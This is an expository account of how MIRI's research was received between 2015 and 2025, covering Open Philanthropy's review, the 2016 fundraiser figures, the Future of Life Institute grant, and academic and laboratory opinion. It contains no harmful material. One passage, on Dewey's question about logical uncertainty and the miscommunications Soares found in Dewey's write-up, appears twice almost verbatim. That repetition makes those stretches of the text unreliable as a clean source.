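Lewis also considered how a donor without the right mathematical background could judge MIRI's work. He suggested looking at industry involvement, endorsement by academics and collaboration, and found the evidence on most of these "pretty thin on the ground". He discounted some of the enthusiasm for logical induction because he thought it came from bloggers already close to MIRI. Soares replied that MIRI had never worked with Scott Aaronson, but confirmed that another of the bloggers had been an unpaid MIRI intern and had tutored its staff.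 MIRI believed that even specialists needed long discussions to appreciate its work. Lewis thought this made matters worse, because donors would have to disregard the best outside check they had. He did not think that earnest assurances could easily justify a turnover of $2 million a year.

Soares called this a reasonable criticism and took much of the blame for the misunderstandings. He had hardly discussed the agenda with Olah, Amodei or Steinhardt, so their doubts didn't surprise him, but Dewey's did, because he had worked with MIRI before and knew the field. Dewey had asked which specific failure an advanced AI system would show if its programmers didn't understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer, when he should have said that MIRI mostly didn't choose its research to prevent particular failures. Midway through the review, Dewey wrote up what he had understood so far, and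 Soares found many miscommunications in it.

This did not persuade Lewis, who replied that blaming a lack of understanding made MIRI look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He saw little hope that MIRI could win over the wider AI community if it couldn't convince Dewey after 100 hours of his time. He also thought MIRI had made a surprising mistake by submitting papers that were not its best by academic standards.

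Soares answered that Beckstead had asked for MIRI's most important results of 2015, and that the papers then went into an outside review they didn't suit. He had warned Beckstead that reviewers were unlikely to rate them highly. Open Philanthropy took this to mean that the reviews would be weak evidence, but Soares had meant that the papers themselves were weak evidence of MIRI's technical ability. If he had been choosing for difficulty alone, he might have sent Critch's paper on cooperation between programs and the grain of truth paper. But MIRI had released only ten papers on its agendas in fifteen months, and Open Philanthropy had its own requirements, so he had little to choose from. The small number of finished papers probably hurt MIRI here, because reviewers had to judge it on intermediate results.

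Soares also explained where his communication with Dewey had gone wrong. Dewey had asked which specific failure an advanced AI system would show if its programmers didn't understand logical uncertainty. Soares had tried to answer, when he should have said that MIRI mostly didn't choose its research to prevent particular failures. Midway through the review, Dewey wrote up his understanding so far, and Soares found many miscommunications in it.

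Soares ended by saying that a cautious donor would be right to wait for clearer successes. Lewis had been disappointed by MIRI's lack of tangible accomplishments four and a half years earlier, and was more disappointed to have to make the same criticism again.

Lewis also bet Carl Shulman $1,000, to go to the winner's choice of charity, that Open Philanthropy's next review would not rate MIRI's research more favourably. He lost, evidently because of the 2017 renewal, and Shulman gave the money to MIRI. Lewis wrote that he was "wiser, albeit poorer", and that MIRI was doing better on a crucial problem than he had supposed.

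The bet tested Open Philanthropy's opinion, which had changed mainly because one machine learning researcher admired *Logical Induction*. The paper was still a preprint when Lewis lost the bet. His complaint that MIRI had too little to show people who couldn't judge the mathematics was still mostly true in 2017, when MIRI added only seven entries to its publication list.

### The 2016 fundraiser

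MIRI opened its fundraiser on 16 September 2016, the same month it linked on its blog to the critical reviews, and asked for at least $750,000. With four days left it had raised about $384,000, which Soares told Lewis was perhaps 35 to 60 per cent of what he would have expected from past fundraisers. By 31 October, 251 donors had given $589,248 (MIRI 2016).

To explain the shortfall, Soares suggested that donors might be leaving MIRI's funding to Open Philanthropy, or might have read the review as a signal to give less. MIRI's October announcement, *MIRI AMA plus updates* (2016), quoted him saying that a few regular donors were giving less than usual. Lewis suspected that a mixed verdict from a respected organisation had made enthusiastic donors less enthusiastic, though he also suggested that donors often hold back in the hope that somebody else will pay.

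MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) favoured a more mundane explanation. MIRI had replaced its usual summer and winter fundraisers with a single one in autumn, and its best guess was that more donors than expected were waiting until the end of the year. MIRI's data supported this only weakly, and MIRI could not rule out a real decline.

The year-end figures mostly settled the question. MIRI had made up the missing $160,000 by 22 December, and its donors gave about $430,000 that month, more than in December 2014 or 2015, when it had run winter fundraisers. MIRI raised $2,285,200 in 2016. Soares had told Lewis that Open Philanthropy expected its grant to bring MIRI's revenue to between $2.1 million and $2.5 million, and the total was near the middle of that range.

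| Money counted | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contributions | $1,584,109 | $2,285,200 | +44% |
| Without Open Philanthropy's $500,000 | $1,584,109 | $1,785,200 | +13% |
| Also without one unusually large gift in each year | $1,365,109 | $1,485,200 | +9% |

The last row excludes gifts of $300,000 from Blake Borgeson in 2016 and $219,000 from an anonymous donor in 2015. MIRI's income grew even without them. Its contributions had grown by 28 per cent in 2015, though, so growth from sources other than Open Philanthropy slowed by about half. The review may explain some of the slowdown. The size of the grant may also explain some of it, since donors have less reason to give when a large foundation is already giving.

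MIRI's supporters were also unusually loyal, measured in dollars. It retained 89 per cent of its 2015 donors' giving, compared with an average of 46 per cent for American charities. It kept 45 per cent of the donors themselves, which is normal, so those who stayed must have been giving more than most. They had presumably made up their minds about MIRI for reasons that a referee or reviewer was unlikely to change.

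Dewey and Beckstead, the Open Philanthropy staff who had carried out much of the review, also helped MIRI with donors that December by listing it among ten reasonably strong options for individuals. MIRI's next fundraiser went better still, passing its third and final target by 27 December, two months after Open Philanthropy renewed its support, according to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017).

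The review therefore probably cost MIRI some money in the autumn of 2016, but there is little evidence of lasting damage. The publication record contributed less to the loss than Lewis's argument suggests. Donors who held back because of the review were responding to specialists' opinions of particular papers, and publishing those papers in a journal would not have answered the advisers' doubts about whether the research would make AI safer.

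### The Future of Life Institute grant

In 2015 MIRI did well in a grant competition judged by academic experts. The Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, ran it with money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. About 300 teams requested a total of about $100 million, and the institute invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals (Future of Life Institute, 2015). About one application in eight succeeded, and the 37 winning projects shared about $7 million, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

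Benya Fallenstein's project at MIRI won $250,000 over three years in a grant competition. Another award gave $1.5 million to a policy research centre, and the other 35 averaged about $150,000. MIRI also administered two grants from the competition: $49,310 for Katja Grace's AI Impacts and $36,750 for Ramana Kumar's work on self-reference in HOL.

In its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the Future of Life Institute promised confidential review by recognised experts, similar to that of the main American scientific funding agencies. Reviewers were to consider rigour, originality, the likelihood of success and the lead researcher's qualifications. Applicants had to submit a full list of publications, but none had to be on the proposal's subject, because the organisers wanted to attract newcomers. This rule must have helped MIRI, because most of the work on its agenda then existed only as technical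 reports.

Fallenstein's project, "Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests", had the same title as the Agent Foundations agenda at the time. The reviewers were in effect assessing a version of the agenda, and they put it in the top eighth when they could have rejected it as too speculative.

However, the competition was meant for research that would go unfunded elsewhere because it was long-term, speculative or outside the mainstream. According to its rules, a good candidate would generally not be a good candidate for the National Science Foundation. Winning therefore doesn't show that an ordinary computer science panel would have supported MIRI.

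Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the fund and explained why in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). GiveWell is the charity evaluator whose staff helped run Open Philanthropy at the time. Open Philanthropy was happy with the panel, which it thought had not unduly favoured either mainstream academics or people already working on AI safety. But some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds, possibly because of pressure to keep budgets small. The research directions Open Philanthropy considered most promising, such as making AI systems' reasoning transparent and helping them cope with unfamiliar situations, were not MIRI's.

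It also disclosed several personal connections. Dewey, who then worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, was highly involved in running the competition. MIRI's former director Muehlhauser was working for GiveWell, and Soares shared a house with two of its analysts. Open Philanthropy joined the process with its own money but did not run it, so these ties are a weak reason to doubt the award.

The papers that came out of the grant got a mixed reception. Revathi Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein*, lists six for the Future of Life Institute, only two of which had passed any outside review by then: the grain of truth paper at UAI and Taylor's workshop paper on quantilizers. The list also includes *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence*, which Open Philanthropy's reviewers liked least. The two groups of experts did not necessarily disagree, since the grant panel had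 judged how promising a plan was and the 2016 reviewers judged what a year of work on it had produced.

### Opinion in universities

There is some evidence that academics' respect for MIRI was growing in 2016. An academic outside both AI and decision theory joined the exchange between Lewis and Soares to say that recognition of MIRI's work was "steadily rising", and that they had heard positive comments from academics who might not have been expected to know of MIRI. They had visited a MIRIx group in Cambridge and found that most of its members were capable people with ordinary academic backgrounds who had joined because of the work itself. People in the field had also told them that, as Soares claimed, professional decision theorists had taken a lot of interest in MIRI's approach at a Cambridge conference in 2015.

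This is one person's impression, and someone who drops in on MIRIx groups is likely to meet academics who already like MIRI. But other evidence points the same way. The senior AI researchers Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Bart Selman of Cornell became MIRI's research advisers in 2015. They spoke at its colloquium series in 2016, as did Tom Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, who were presidents of AAAI and IJCAI when the Future of Life Institute announced its grants. Yudkowsky gave a distinguished speaker lecture at Stanford, and Critch presented logical induction at Princeton, Harvard and MIT. Logical induction had not passed peer review when he gave those talks, so at least some universities were willing to host talks on work that had not.

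The two UAI papers were useful mainly as a signal. Lewis, who was mostly critical of MIRI's results, called them "heartening". Bensinger said that, of the papers MIRI had sent to Open Philanthropy, it had written only the grain of truth paper with publication and academic outreach in mind. *Safely Interruptible Agents* also reached people outside UAI's readership. MIRI's fundraising post mentioned that the paper had received positive attention from Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company.

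Open Philanthropy was concerned that MIRI had limited engagement with mainstream academia and, apart from Taylor, very little hands-on experience of machine learning. It thought safety research worked best when closely tied to the latest machine learning. More refereed papers in logic or decision theory would have addressed the first concern but not the second.

It also complained that MIRI's undiplomatic manner put AI researchers off alignment, and it mentioned unprofessional behaviour by some of MIRI's staff. Researchers who stayed away for these reasons were not reacting to MIRI's publication record. MIRI had argued publicly about AI risk long before it had a research programme, so much of this reputation probably predates the papers. Refereed work might still have helped a little by showing sceptics that MIRI's staff could write for specialists in terms they used themselves.

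In its review of 2016, MIRI said it had spent a lot of time writing up results that year, and that Soares considered this one of its main errors. It planned to spend less time on papers in 2017. Academic outreach events and paper-writing remained priorities, but MIRI considered both less important than it had the previous August.

Universities were meanwhile starting their own alignment research. MIRI had won $75,000 from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity for a corrigibility project with Russell, but cancelled the project because it could not fill the postdoctoral position in time. Russell then received a much larger grant from Open Philanthropy to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The two organisations got on well and advertised a joint research internship for summer 2017. But a young academic who cared about alignment no longer had to choose between MIRI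 and a conventional career.

### The machine learning laboratories

Open Philanthropy's review is also the best evidence of what laboratory researchers thought of MIRI's work. According to MIRI (2016), two of the four technical advisers worked at leading laboratories, Chris Olah at Google Brain and Dario Amodei at OpenAI. Amodei already knew MIRI's ideas, as he and Steinhardt had joined Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in a published discussion of its strategy in October 2013.

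The advisers and the people deciding on the grant doubted the agenda but generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having described the alignment problem early. Open Philanthropy reported their opinions as a group, so we can't tell how Amodei's or Olah's differed from the others'. Judging by the summary, people at the laboratories respected MIRI for raising the problem but were sceptical of its approach to solving it.

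MIRI said that in 2015 it had built closer relationships with people at DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI. In 2016 it worked with researchers from other institutions on safety environments for OpenAI Gym, a set of standard tests for learning agents. Soares helped moderate a question session on AI safety at an OpenAI event, and appeared on a panel in Oxford with DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that Soares joined a technical safety panel at a conference in Asilomar, California, with people from DeepMind, OpenAI and academia. The panel included an exchange with Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research.

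Most of this was conversation, though. *Safely Interruptible Agents* appears to be the only paper on MIRI's list for these years that someone at a leading AI laboratory wrote as part of their job. Leike joined DeepMind after writing the grain of truth paper. Christiano, who had helped develop reflective oracles, was at OpenAI by early 2017. MIRI published a post on why he and its researchers were pursuing different directions.

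The publication record probably explains little of this. Laboratory researchers read preprints all the time, and Olah, Amodei and their colleagues released *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a preprint. The researchers' main reason for not taking up MIRI's agenda was that they expected advanced AI to come from machine learning, and MIRI's theorems didn't depend on machine learning or explain much about it.

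### Standing since 2024

After adopting its nondisclosure policy in 2018, MIRI published less and put less of its work through peer review. The table covers the papers on MIRI's own list, counted the same way as before.

| Years | Entries | Preprints and technical reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2017 | 50 | 24 | 48% |
| 2018–2021 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 2022–2023 | 0 | – | – |
| 2024–2025 | 7 | 7 | 100% |

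The only refereed entries after 2017 are Armstrong's NIPS paper and a workshop paper by Kosoy. Of the seven recent papers, five are arXiv preprints and two are technical reports. Some may still reach a journal, as the three articles on agenda topics did after three years or more. Most of the seven are about governance, including how countries could verify an agreement on AI development, what safety evaluations can and cannot establish, and what it would take to halt dangerous AI work.

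A preprint probably matters less for this kind of work. Policy institutes often publish their own reports, and a government official is more likely to ask whether a verification scheme would work than which journal published it. MIRI's authors have also changed. Peter Barnett is an author of six of the seven papers, and none has an author from MIRI's list for 2014–2017. The Agent Foundations team has left, so the quality of the earlier papers is a poor guide to the competence of the people now writing MIRI's research.

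Yudkowsky and Soares are the main link between the two periods. In September 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that, as is normal for such books, did not go through academic peer review. MIRI's publications page includes a preprint from that November, but the latest title in its books section is from 2017.
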